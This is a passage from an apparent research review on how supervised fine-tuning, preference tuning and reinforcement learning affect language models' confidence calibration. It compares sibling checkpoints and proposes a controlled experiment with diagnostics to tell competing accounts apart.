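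Smaller changes caused some problems. Skipping the written analysis raised the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Another of Damani and colleagues' models, trained on math after a short round of supervised fine-tuning, was only 43.8% accurate on unseen datasets. It often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. The problem was with the model's answers rather than its confidence, but it shows how strongly such training can tie a model to one format.

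The evidence is mixed on whether calibration transfers from one measure of confidence to another. CalibSFT also improved calibration when the researchers estimated confidence from token probabilities or from agreement among samples, but Steyvers and colleagues found that supervised training on one way of expressing confidence mostly failed to improve another. The CalibSFT researchers also tried four formats for stated confidence, including words such as "low" and "high", but they trained a separate model for each, so the experiment doesn't test whether calibration transfers between formats.

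Researchers have found broader transfer across formats for a related skill. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach 12 models to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. On 12 families of distributions not used in training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. The improvement persisted when the prompt was reworded and extended to requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city, where the models gave much more varied answers. Some models became worse at arithmetic.

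Here "calibration" means that a model's outputs follow the distribution a user asked for. The training prompts stated that distribution, so the task required no information about the model's own reliability. The study shows that fine-tuning can make output probabilities more accurate across formats, but it can't show that confidence in answers would transfer equally well.

None of these tests closely resembles ordinary conversation. Wu and colleagues came closer by training models to flag which claims in a longer solution they were unsure of. They had no labels for individual claims, so they used the correctness of the final answer as an indirect signal, which works only when there is a final answer to check.

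It is also unclear whether the models' better ranking on new datasets comes from recognizing likely mistakes or only from tracking output consistency. Most of the trained predictors that Yax and colleagues studied did the latter on new topics.

### What this implies for ordinary RLHF

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLVR and RLCR used the same algorithm on the same questions but had opposite effects on Qwen2.5's calibration, so reinforcement learning itself is not the obstacle. RLCR's success still doesn't show that ordinary RLHF teaches calibration, because no part of the RLHF reward measures the gap between confidence and correctness.

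The RLVR results are more relevant to RLHF because neither method rewards calibration. On unseen datasets, RLVR raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 for Qwen2.5 and left it at 0.48 for OLMo. In Lee and Lee's experiments, it raised ECE from 0.34 to 0.48 for Qwen3. If a model doesn't become calibrated from being rewarded for correct answers, it seems even less likely to do so when rewarded for answers that people prefer, since preference is a less reliable sign of correctness.

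That argument is only suggestive, because RLHF differs from these RLVR runs in two ways that could matter. The RLVR models never stated their confidence during training, whereas preference data contain both hedged and assertive answers, so RLHF can change how a model expresses doubt. Damani and colleagues also trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. RLHF normally includes one, which may preserve some of the starting model's calibration.

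Human preferences can in principle be used to reward calibration, and Leng and colleagues' repaired reward models did lower ECE. But a reward learned from comparisons does not favor stating 70% instead of 100% for an answer that is right 70% of the time, whereas the squared error in RLCR does.

In the OLMo experiment, the model had already been through preference tuning, and RLCR still raised its AUROC on unseen datasets from 0.56 to 0.65. So the model could still learn calibration that transfers after preference tuning. The experiment doesn't show whether RLCR uncovered an ability left over from pretraining or taught a new one.

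These studies also don't show what would happen if preference training came after or alongside RLCR. A developer could reward calibration on questions with checkable answers and use human preferences for everything else. The model might then keep its better ranking in conversations, but a reward model that gives confident answers higher scores would raise its stated confidence there.

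## What comparisons of models trained from the same base have shown

The accounts make different predictions. If rewards for preferred answers cause overconfidence, a model should stay calibrated through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses log loss, and become overconfident during preference tuning. If training changes only how the model expresses confidence, it should sharpen the model's probabilities by a similar factor on every kind of question, and some measure of its confidence should still rank right answers above wrong ones. If trained calibration is local, it should depend more on how similar the test questions are to the training questions than on the training method.

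Researchers can test these predictions on sibling models, which start from the same base and differ in one known part of their later training.

### Checkpoints released after each stage

Many developers release a base model and a finished chat model. Comparing the two shows the combined effect of all the training in between. A few projects also release a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ten such series from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr projects to study how models respond to users' dialects. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), and in the newer series reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The same checkpoints could be used to study calibration stage by stage.

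Most of the preference labels in these series came from other language models rather than people. The comparisons show what the DPO objective does, but human raters might have favored different answers.

Closed models offer much less evidence. OpenAI published GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training in 2023, but the reports on newer models that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed give no calibration figures for either stage.

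### Confident errors in the Tülu 3 series

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed stage-by-stage figures. They asked each model 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and works, and took its most likely answer. They call an answer a confident error if it is wrong and the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92, that mean is the square root of their product, or 0.954.

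These are the results for the Tülu 3 series, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Stage | Share of answers with confidence of at least 0.95 | Confident errors | Accuracy of those answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 6.8% | 63 | 96% |
| SFT | 14.4% | 258 | 92% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 88% |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 852 | 87% |

A calibrated model would be right on at least 95% of these very confident answers. Only the base model met that standard. SFT quadrupled the confident errors because it doubled both the number of very confident answers and the share of them that were wrong. DPO added the most confident errors (363), and RLVR added another 231 even though its reward depends on correctness.

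SFT and DPO each lowered the accuracy of the very confident answers by about 4 percentage points. This is evidence against the view that maximizing reward harms calibration but minimizing log loss does not.

The Zephyr series, built on Mistral-7B, seems to show the opposite pattern, but the way confidence was measured probably explains most of the apparent improvement after SFT. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answers in sentences of about 11 tokens, while the base model's answers have about 3. Ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have many alternatives, so they pull a sentence's average probability below the threshold even when the model gives the fact itself a high probability. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than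 the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

They also measured the spread of the probabilities for the first token, which doesn't depend on answer length. The spread narrowed at every stage in both series. This measure has its own weakness, because a model that starts most replies with "The" will have a predictable first token whether or not it can answer the question.

Prompt format explains part of the increase in a separate comparison of base and finished models:

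| Confident errors | Base, with examples in the prompt | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their figures support this for Mistral at most. Dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase in overconfidence for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The plain prompt also lacked the worked examples that the base models received, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the format from that of the weights.

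The paper gives three different counts (63, 38 and 23) of confident errors for the base Llama-3.1-8B on the same number of questions. The instruction-tuned version is less accurate than the base model in the main comparison but more accurate in the breakdown by question set. Confident errors increase in every version of the figures, so the direction is believable, but the claimed 10- to 35-fold increases are much less certain.

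### Repeating DPO on the same pairs

In one of the paper's experiments, Huang and colleagues avoided the main weakness of public checkpoints by training the models themselves. They ran DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct for ten passes through the same preference data. They trained a second copy with a modified objective that limits the benefit of widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers.

| Passes through the data | Ordinary DPO: confident errors | Accuracy | ECE | Limited DPO: confident errors | Accuracy | ECE |
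| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 0.282 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 0.279 |
| 5 | 2,045 | 45.8% | 0.354 | 1,610 | 47.5% | 0.298 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 0.410 | 1,480 | 47.6% | 0.363 |

The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training. One pass of ordinary DPO hardly changed that count, but more passes did. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.128 between the first pass and the tenth, and lower accuracy accounts for only about 0.05 of that rise. The rest must come from higher confidence, which is good evidence that further DPO training makes a model more overconfident.

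After ten passes, the limited version made fewer confident errors than before training and its accuracy held steady, but its overall calibration worsened, with ECE rising to 0.363. It must have become more overconfident at some confidence levels below the 0.95 threshold.

### One model trained three ways

A stronger design trains copies of the same model on the same questions with different methods. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using training questions from seven benchmarks. They trained one copy with SFT, one with DPO and one with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1,600 steps each.

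For four multiple-choice or classification tasks, they measured the probability of the chosen label. For math and trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of "Yes". The averages over the seven benchmarks were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
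| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly did best. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell with both methods. They attribute those falls to higher accuracy, which fits GRPO well, since its accuracy rose by 2.4 points and its ECE fell by 2.8. DPO lowered the average AUROC, almost entirely because AUROC on grade-school math fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The changes on the other six benchmarks nearly cancel out.

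The trivia results show what each objective did to the probabilities. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. These are the fifth and sixth groups, where accuracy crosses 50%:

| Model | Fifth group: confidence | Accuracy | Sixth group: confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 100% | 45% | 100% | 59% |
| SFT | 46% | 44% | 64% | 64% |
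| GRPO | 1% | 44% | 96% | 67% |
| DPO | 29% | 42% | 100% | 62% |

GRPO training gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No" about whether its own answer was right, and 0 for an incorrect one. The best policy under that reward is to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong and "No" otherwise, and the GRPO model came very close to this. Its probability of "Yes" looks badly miscalibrated, but it could only switch between "No" and "Yes" so close to the correct threshold if it had a decent estimate of its chance of being right. This supports the view that a model can retain self-knowledge after training even when its answer probabilities are poor.

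None of this training used human preferences. Each DPO pair contrasted a correct answer with a wrong label or, for math and trivia, an empty reply. The test questions also came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so SFT's low ECE of 0.034 is evidence only of local calibration.

### Does supervised fine-tuning harm or restore calibration?

SFT made Llama-3.1-8B more overconfident in the Tülu 3 series but removed most of Qwen3-4B's overconfidence. Earlier results on SFT are also mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral-7B model stayed fairly well calibrated after SFT and lost its calibration after DPO, whereas He and colleagues found that SFT raised confidence whether or not accuracy improved.

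The results conflict partly because the models started with different calibration. The base model in the Tülu 3 series was already close to calibrated at high confidence, so further training could improve its calibration only slightly but could make it much worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been trained with reinforcement learning and often assigned near-certainty to answers that were wrong half the time, so almost any training that moved its probabilities toward its actual accuracy would have helped.

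The training data probably matter more. Log loss trains a model to match the answers in its data. Xie and colleagues' data contained thousands of questions like those in the test, including examples of the model's own wrong answers with "No" as the target. The Tülu 3 mixture has about 940,000 general examples, and many of the replies presumably state facts the model had never learned. A model trained to state such facts confidently may learn to state false claims just as confidently. So log loss can produce calibration on questions like those in the data and overconfidence on obscure trivia, as the local view predicts.

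Two models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can differ greatly, because the term specifies only the loss function. The source of the training answers matters even when all of them are correct. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the worked solutions supplied with a set of math problems, its accuracy on that set fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they fine-tuned it on correct solutions it had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

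The studies also measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues counted replies with the same meaning as one answer, while Huang and colleagues measured the probability of one exact string of tokens. A model that settles on a single wording for its answers becomes more confident by the second measure but not by the first. Nobody appears to have applied both measures to every checkpoint in one series, which would show how much of the conflict this difference explains.

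### When answer probabilities and stated confidence disagree

The choice of readout can even reverse the result within a single study. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on school science (ARC-Easy), academic and professional subjects (MMLU), and common sense (CommonsenseQA). They measured the probability of the chosen option and then asked the model how likely that option was to be right. The table gives ECE before and after tuning:

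| Model | Science: probability | Science: stated | MMLU: probability | MMLU: stated | Common sense: probability | Common sense: stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.353 → 0.228 | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 | 0.016 → 0.127 | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.108 → 0.119 | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 | 0.051 → 0.152 | 0.249 → 0.276 |
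| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 | 0.077 → 0.115 | 0.240 → 0.159 |

The ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons. Lower accuracy can't be the general explanation, because accuracy rose or stayed about the same in eight of them. Mistral's accuracy on common sense rose from 57% to 69%, but its ECE tripled.

The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons. It could have fallen without the tuned models learning anything about their own reliability, because tuning raised average stated confidence in every comparison and the base models' stated confidence had often been far too low. On school science, the base Llama model's stated confidence averaged 49%, and its accuracy was 82%. The tuned version had the same accuracy but an average stated confidence of 90%, so a large underconfidence became a small overconfidence.

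This also explains why Proskurina and colleagues' results conflict with *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, where tuning raised the ECE of stated percentages for all six models. That study asked about each of the four options in turn, so only a quarter of the options were right and any rise in confidence was likely to worsen calibration. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen, which was right between 57% and 85% of the time. A general increase in stated confidence would produce both results.

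### Is the change the same in every context?

The calibration of the answer probabilities worsened much more on some question sets than on others. Mistral's ECE rose by 0.02 on school science and by 0.21 on MMLU. The gap was smaller in Huang and colleagues' breakdown by question set, but ECE still rose more on questions about obscure facts than on ordinary trivia for all five models listed.

Uneven damage to calibration doesn't rule out uniform sharpening, however. In the earlier illustration where training multiplied the log-odds by 2.5, a confidence of 0.70 rose by 19 points. A confidence of 0.99 would rise by only 1 point, because it has almost no room left. Calibration will therefore worsen much more in contexts where the base model was often unsure than in those where it was usually sure. Mistral's base version was indeed much less sure on MMLU than on school science.

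Comparing ECE before and after training can't show whether a change was uniform. A better test is whether a temperature fitted in one context also works in others. Xiao and colleagues' results on that test differed from model to model.

### Before, during and after reasoning

Choosing a readout is harder for models that reason in writing, because their confidence can change as they write. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of math problems. They trained one by SFT on a larger model's correct solutions, another by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the copy wrote its own solutions and the larger model supplied a target for every token. None of the copies was trained on human preferences.

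Their measure of confidence is how concentrated the model's probabilities for the next token are. Before any reasoning, they used it to predict whether the model would solve the problem. After reasoning, they compared an ordinary majority vote among many solutions with a vote among only the most confident tenth. The table averages four sets of competition and other math problems:

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy: vote among all solutions | Accuracy: vote among the most confident tenth |
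| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The reinforcement learning model's confidence was the least informative before reasoning and the most informative afterward. During reasoning, the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model's confidence was the most informative. When Li and colleagues cut off low-confidence solutions early, reducing the model's token use to 30% of its usual level, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. The distilled model's confidence was informative at first, but late in a solution it was higher on wrong attempts than on right ones.

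An AUROC of 0.320 is well below chance. On MATH500, the largest of the four sets, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.255, so reversing its ranking would give 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734. Its first-token probabilities did contain information about difficulty, but they tended to be higher on harder problems. The first-token measure reflects only how predictable the opening of the reply is, and a model may open its replies to hard problems with a more standard phrase than it uses for easy ones.

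These results measure ranking, not ECE, and cover only math. They show that even for one model on one subject, whether reinforcement learning improved confidence depends on when confidence is measured. Reinforcement learning would look better than distillation if confidence were measured only at the end, and worse if it were measured only at the start.

### Rewording the question

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with the chat version, which was trained with RLHF on human preferences. They tested both on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They collected twelve answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. The twelve answers came from a single wording of the question in one condition and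 from six paraphrases, with two answers to each, in another.

| AUROC | TriviaQA: one wording | TriviaQA: six wordings | Natural Questions: one wording | Natural Questions: six wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |

With one wording, the chat model's answers were a clearly worse guide to correctness than the base model's. Changing the wording closed about half of that gap by improving the chat model's result, while the base model's hardly changed.

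One plausible reason is that tuning makes a model's answers to any one wording of a question less varied. If a model gives the same answer twelve times, we can't tell from the sample whether it knows the fact well or always makes the same guess. But a guess is more likely to change when the wording does, so paraphrasing the question reveals some of the uncertainty. Cox and colleagues also found that differences between wordings made up a larger share of the total spread for the chat model than for the base model.

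The recovery suggests that some of the original signal survives tuning. The remaining gap could be a real loss or uncertainty that six paraphrases don't reveal. The chat model went through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't show which caused the change.

### Probes at each stage

If training hid a model's knowledge instead of erasing it, probes should do about as well on later checkpoints as on earlier ones. The available results mostly fit this prediction. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares probes that classify statements as true or false across the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Post-training lowered the probes' error at both sizes, however many labeled examples the researchers used. When Huang and colleagues applied DPO repeatedly, ECE rose sharply, but probes on a late layer separated confident right answers from confident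 errors about equally well before training and after ten passes (AUROCs of 0.809 and 0.804).

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested OLMo 2 at successive training stages on a simpler task. The prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text and then asks for one person's task. SFT brought by far the largest improvement. The 7-billion-parameter model failed on 194 of 400 trials before post-training, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. A probe for the right answer improved from 0.787 to 0.953 at the SFT stage and then leveled off.

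The OLMo results support the survival view only indirectly, because they concern the truth of a statement and the recall of a person's task, not a model's confidence in its own answer. They also come from probes that researchers refitted at each checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that, during reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted once at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of refitted probes fell only to 0.792. So when an old probe fails on a newer checkpoint, the information may have moved within the model rather than disappeared.

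### Why a change between stages doesn't identify its cause

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that comparisons of public post-training checkpoints are observational and do not isolate the effect of any one training objective. In the Tülu 3 series, for example, the SFT and DPO stages differ in their loss functions, prompts, sources of answers and amount of training. Any of these differences could have caused the 363 confident errors that appeared at the DPO stage.

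The order of the stages also matters. DPO starts from the model SFT produced, and the same change in log-odds can affect confidence very differently depending on how confident that model already is. Adding 2 to the log-odds of an answer raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises 0.90 only to 0.985. If SFT has already made a model very confident, DPO has less room to raise its confidence, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that DPO inherently raises confidence less than SFT does. Running the stages in the opposite order could reverse that conclusion.

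The public recipes allow better-controlled comparisons. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a model trained on particular documents, used the developers' own scripts to repeat OLMo 2's post-training on one model that had seen the documents and a control that had not. Kou and colleagues repeated only the DPO stage for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, adding 60,000 preference pairs that favored replies in the user's dialect. They gave matched controls the same number of ordinary pairs. The same approach would work for pairs that favor confident or hedged answers.

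Their results also show that one training run is not enough to measure the effect reliably. The added pairs raised their measure of dialect matching above the control in all four runs, but by 0.090 in one and only 0.023 to 0.030 in the others. Each public series has a single checkpoint per stage, so a difference of that size between two stages could partly reflect chance variation between runs.

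## An experiment that could tell the accounts apart

Existing comparisons of sibling models either changed several parts of the training at once or used no human preferences. The experiment proposed below would avoid both problems and also vary the topics each sibling is trained on. Nobody appears to have run it.

### Five siblings from one checkpoint

Every sibling starts from the same base model and the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint. One gets no further training. The other four go through reinforcement learning on the same kinds of questions, with the same algorithm and the same penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Only the reward differs:

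| Sibling | Reward for a reply |
| --- | --- |
| SFT | None, because training stops here |
| Preference | Score from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of replies |
| Corrected preference | Score from the same reward model after a correction for its bias toward high confidence |
| Scoring rule | $c - (q - c)^2$ |
| Shuffled control | $c - (q - c')^2$ |

Here $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in Damani and colleagues' method. The shuffled control gives the same reward for a right answer, but its confidence term uses $c'$, the outcome of a different question on the same topic.

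Suppose the model is right on 60% of anatomy questions and 85% of pharmacology questions. The shuffled control then gets the highest reward by stating 60% confidence on every anatomy question and 85% on every pharmacology question. Because it learns only its accuracy on each topic, its expected calibration error (ECE) on those topics could be close to zero while its AUROC within each topic stayed at 0.50. If the scoring-rule sibling ranks answers better than this control, the improvement must come from the link between its confidence and the particular answer.

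The correction to the reward model comes from Leng and colleagues and favors high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Comparing the two preference siblings shows how much of the overconfidence comes from the reward model's bias. Comparing a preference sibling with the scoring-rule sibling is harder to interpret, because only the scoring-rule sibling is rewarded for being right.

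All four siblings should be trained with the same large share of prompts that ask for a stated confidence. Kou and colleagues found no change in held-out dialect features when they added 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 dialect pairs to the preference data. The effect appeared only at 60,000 pairs, a third of the total. If only 1% of the prompts asked for confidence, a null result would be weak evidence, because the share might have been too small to produce an effect.

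People should make the comparisons, not other language models, which supply the preference labels in most open training recipes. The comparisons have to cover a limited set of topics, because data as broad as a commercial chatbot's would leave no unfamiliar topics to test on. This limits what the experiment can show, since a preference sibling that transfers badly might have transferred better with broader data.

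### Crossing the topics

If a model trained on medicine is worse calibrated on law, the reason might be that law is unfamiliar or that the law questions are harder. To separate these, researchers can train every kind of sibling twice, once on each group of topics, and test both versions on everything. Here is a hypothetical result, with overconfidence in percentage points:

| | Tested on medicine | Tested on law |
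| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on medicine | 4 | 12 |
| Trained on law | 10 | 6 |

The model trained on medicine makes the cost of an unfamiliar topic look like 8 points, and the model trained on law makes it look like 4. Comparing the two models on the same questions gives 6 points for each subject. In general, if $G_{s,t}$ is the overconfidence of a sibling trained on $s$ and tested on $t$, the cost of unfamiliarity is

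$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(G_{A,B} - G_{B,B}) + (G_{B,A} - G_{A,A})\bigr].$$

Each bracket compares two siblings on one set of questions, so the difficulty of the questions cancels.

Whole topics have to stay out of training, because the effects of training spread to related material. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, researchers inserted documents into the training data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and held out a matched partner for each. For the held-out arXiv papers, the average log-probability per token was 0.042 higher than under a model that saw none of the inserted documents. Including a paper added only another 0.023. About 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, so the model had probably become familiar with arXiv papers in general.

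### Five distances from the training data

Each version first answers new questions on the topics it trained on, then questions on topics that only the other version trained on. The topic groups should include some closely related pairs, such as anatomy and physiology, as well as distant ones, such as anatomy and contract law, to show whether transfer fades gradually as topics become less similar.

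The third test asks the same questions in a different answer format. A model trained to give free-text answers with a percentage for its confidence might have to choose from lettered options, or say "likely" instead of giving a number. Listing options makes guessing easier, so accuracy should be reported separately for each format.

In the fourth test, all the siblings judge the same pool of answers, which includes answers from each of them. The answers should always appear in the user's message, because chatbots state much more confidence in answers presented as their own.

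The last test uses tasks with several steps, such as finding a document, extracting a figure and doing a calculation with it. The model states its confidence that the whole task will succeed. If it has a 90% chance of getting each of five independent steps right, it will complete the task only 59% of the time. A model that had learned to report 90% for a single step might also report 90% for the whole task, which would make it overconfident by 31 points on the task even if it were perfectly calibrated on the steps.

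*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports a jump of similar size in the other direction, from training on tool use to a test on chemistry questions. The training was a form of distillation, in which a model learns from target outputs, and used no human preferences. The standard version's calibration collapsed on chemistry, while that of a version whose confidence targets came from the model's measured success rate transferred much better. Even after further training on chemistry, the standard version had an ECE of 0.513, compared with 0.126 for the other. Later training can therefore undo calibration, and a natural extension of the experiment would add a sibling model that goes through preference tuning after training with the scoring rule.

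### Borrowing a temperature

The first diagnostic tests whether miscalibration has the same shape everywhere. Researchers fit a temperature in one context and apply it in another. They then compare the result with a temperature fitted in the second context itself:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{raw}} - E_{\text{borrowed}}}{E_{\text{raw}} - E_{\text{own}}}$$

Each $E$ is an ECE in the second context, measured with no temperature scaling, with the borrowed temperature, or with the context's own temperature. If these are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.03, then $R$ is 0.88, so the borrowed temperature achieves 88% of the reduction in ECE that the context's own temperature achieves. A value near zero means that the borrowed temperature doesn't help, and a negative value means that it makes calibration worse. The ratio is meaningful only where the context's own temperature clearly improves calibration. The same method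 works for stated confidence if researchers convert it to log-odds first.

A second version of the experiment needs no labels. In each context, researchers plot the tuned model's log-odds for an answer to each question against the SFT model's. If preference tuning multiplied the log-odds by 2.5 everywhere, the slope will be about 2.5 in every context. If the slopes differ between contexts, no single temperature can undo the change.

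The result needs a benchmark, because the SFT model may itself be better calibrated in some contexts than in others. Researchers can artificially sharpen the SFT model's probabilities by a factor of 2.5 and compute $R$ for the sharpened model. This model differs from the original only in uniform sharpening, so a preference sibling should have the same $R$ if preference training had only that effect.

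### Error and distance

For the second diagnostic, researchers measure how calibration error grows with distance from the training questions. They can use Yax and colleagues' measure, the average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. In the crossed design, every question on a training topic is close to one version's training data and far from the other's, so researchers can vary the distance while keeping the question the same.

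Yax and colleagues list their reliance on a single text-embedding model as a limitation. Repeating the analysis with a second one would show whether the trend depends on the choice of embedding model. The experiment should also plot separate curves for the level of confidence and the ranking of answers.

### Confident errors

The third diagnostic tests whether a model that keeps giving the same answer is less confident when that answer is wrong. Researchers should take all the questions on which the model gives the same answer in at least nine of ten samples, whether or not that answer is correct, and compute the AUROC of its confidence within that set. Measuring ECE on the wrong answers alone would repeat the quiz of confident errors, which every fallible model fails. If the model's confidence tracks only its consistency, the AUROC would be about 0.50, because consistency hardly varies within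 the set. A higher AUROC would mean that the model has some other information about whether its answer is wrong.

Preference tuning can make answers more consistent, and that would change which questions are in the test. The researchers should therefore repeat the test on a fixed set of questions, chosen by how consistently the SFT sibling answers them.

Only some of a context's questions are useful for this test. Suppose a context has 1,300 questions, the model is highly consistent on half of them, and it is right on 90% of that half. That leaves 585 right answers and 65 wrong ones, enough to distinguish an AUROC of about 0.61 from chance with 80% power.

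### Knowing oneself better than one's sibling

For the fourth diagnostic, researchers train each of two sibling models to predict its own accuracy and the other's, as Kadavath and colleagues did with their models A and B. The advantage of self-prediction is the average AUROC of the two self-predictions minus that of the two cross-predictions. This cancels out any difference in how well the two models predict in general. In Kadavath and colleagues' data, the advantage was only 0.013.

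Other attempts to find such an advantage have mostly failed. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared five predictors and five target models without any training and found no systematic advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied a related skill, predicting how a change to the prompt would affect a model's answer. In that study, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to predict each other's behavior as accurately as their own.

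*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason. The study fitted probes to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they read questions, to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On ordinary test sets, probes on a different model did about as well as probes on the model itself. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems, so one model's estimate of its own chances of being right also predicted the other's chances well.

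When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's in predicting its success on factual questions, but still had no advantage in math. The factual result may overstate how much extra information a model's activations contain about its own success. On these questions, any signal that the other model will succeed predicts the wrong result for the target model, so part of the difference could come from a handicap to the probe trained on the other model. Even so, such a handicap would mean that the other model's activations contain information about that model's own success.

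Siblings probably agree even more often than unrelated models, so this diagnostic needs the most data. If they disagree on 10% of questions, a context with 1,300 questions provides only 130 useful ones. Detecting an AUROC of 0.55 against chance takes roughly 1,050 disagreements, which at that rate means more than 10,000 questions. Comparing two predictors could take even more. Researchers would probably have to pool several contexts or use siblings trained on different topics, which should disagree more.

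### What each account predicts

Two of the four accounts, that preference training rewards confidence and that calibration survives, are mainly about the preference sibling. The other two are about the scoring-rule sibling.

| Diagnostic | Preference training rewards confidence | Calibration survives | Trained calibration is local | Calibration transfers when rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
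| Borrowed temperature | The preference sibling needs a higher temperature than the SFT sibling, perhaps a different one in each context | One temperature works almost as well as each context's own | A temperature fitted on familiar topics fails on new ones | New contexts need little correction |
| Error and distance | Overconfidence is present even close to the training data | After correction, error grows no faster than the SFT sibling's | Error grows until it matches the shuffled control's | Error stays below the shuffled control's at every distance |
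| Confident errors | Stated confidence separates them less well than the SFT sibling's | A probe separates them as well as in the SFT sibling | AUROC exceeds 0.50 only on familiar topics | AUROC exceeds 0.50 on new topics too |
| Self against sibling | No clear prediction | The advantage is the same before and after tuning | No advantage on new topics beyond what consistency explains | An advantage on new topics, if confidence draws on the model's own state |
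| Result that would refute it | At equal accuracy, the preference sibling is no more confident than the SFT sibling, or is better calibrated on new topics | Every readout of the preference sibling ranks answers worse than the SFT sibling's best one | The scoring-rule sibling does as well on new topics as on familiar ones, and better than the control | The scoring-rule sibling does no better than the control on new topics |

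Before training starts, researchers should fix their predictions and how large a difference must be to count. Kou and colleagues preregistered their predictions and reported that several failed, including the prediction that the effect would rise gradually with the number of added pairs. Without the registration, they could easily have presented the jump at 60,000 pairs as what they had expected.

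Most of the accounts can be true together. Preference tuning might raise the probabilities of a model's answers everywhere but leave the information in its activations intact, which would support both the view that tuning rewards confidence and the view that calibration survives. The scoring rule could also succeed under either view, and it might transfer because that information survives.

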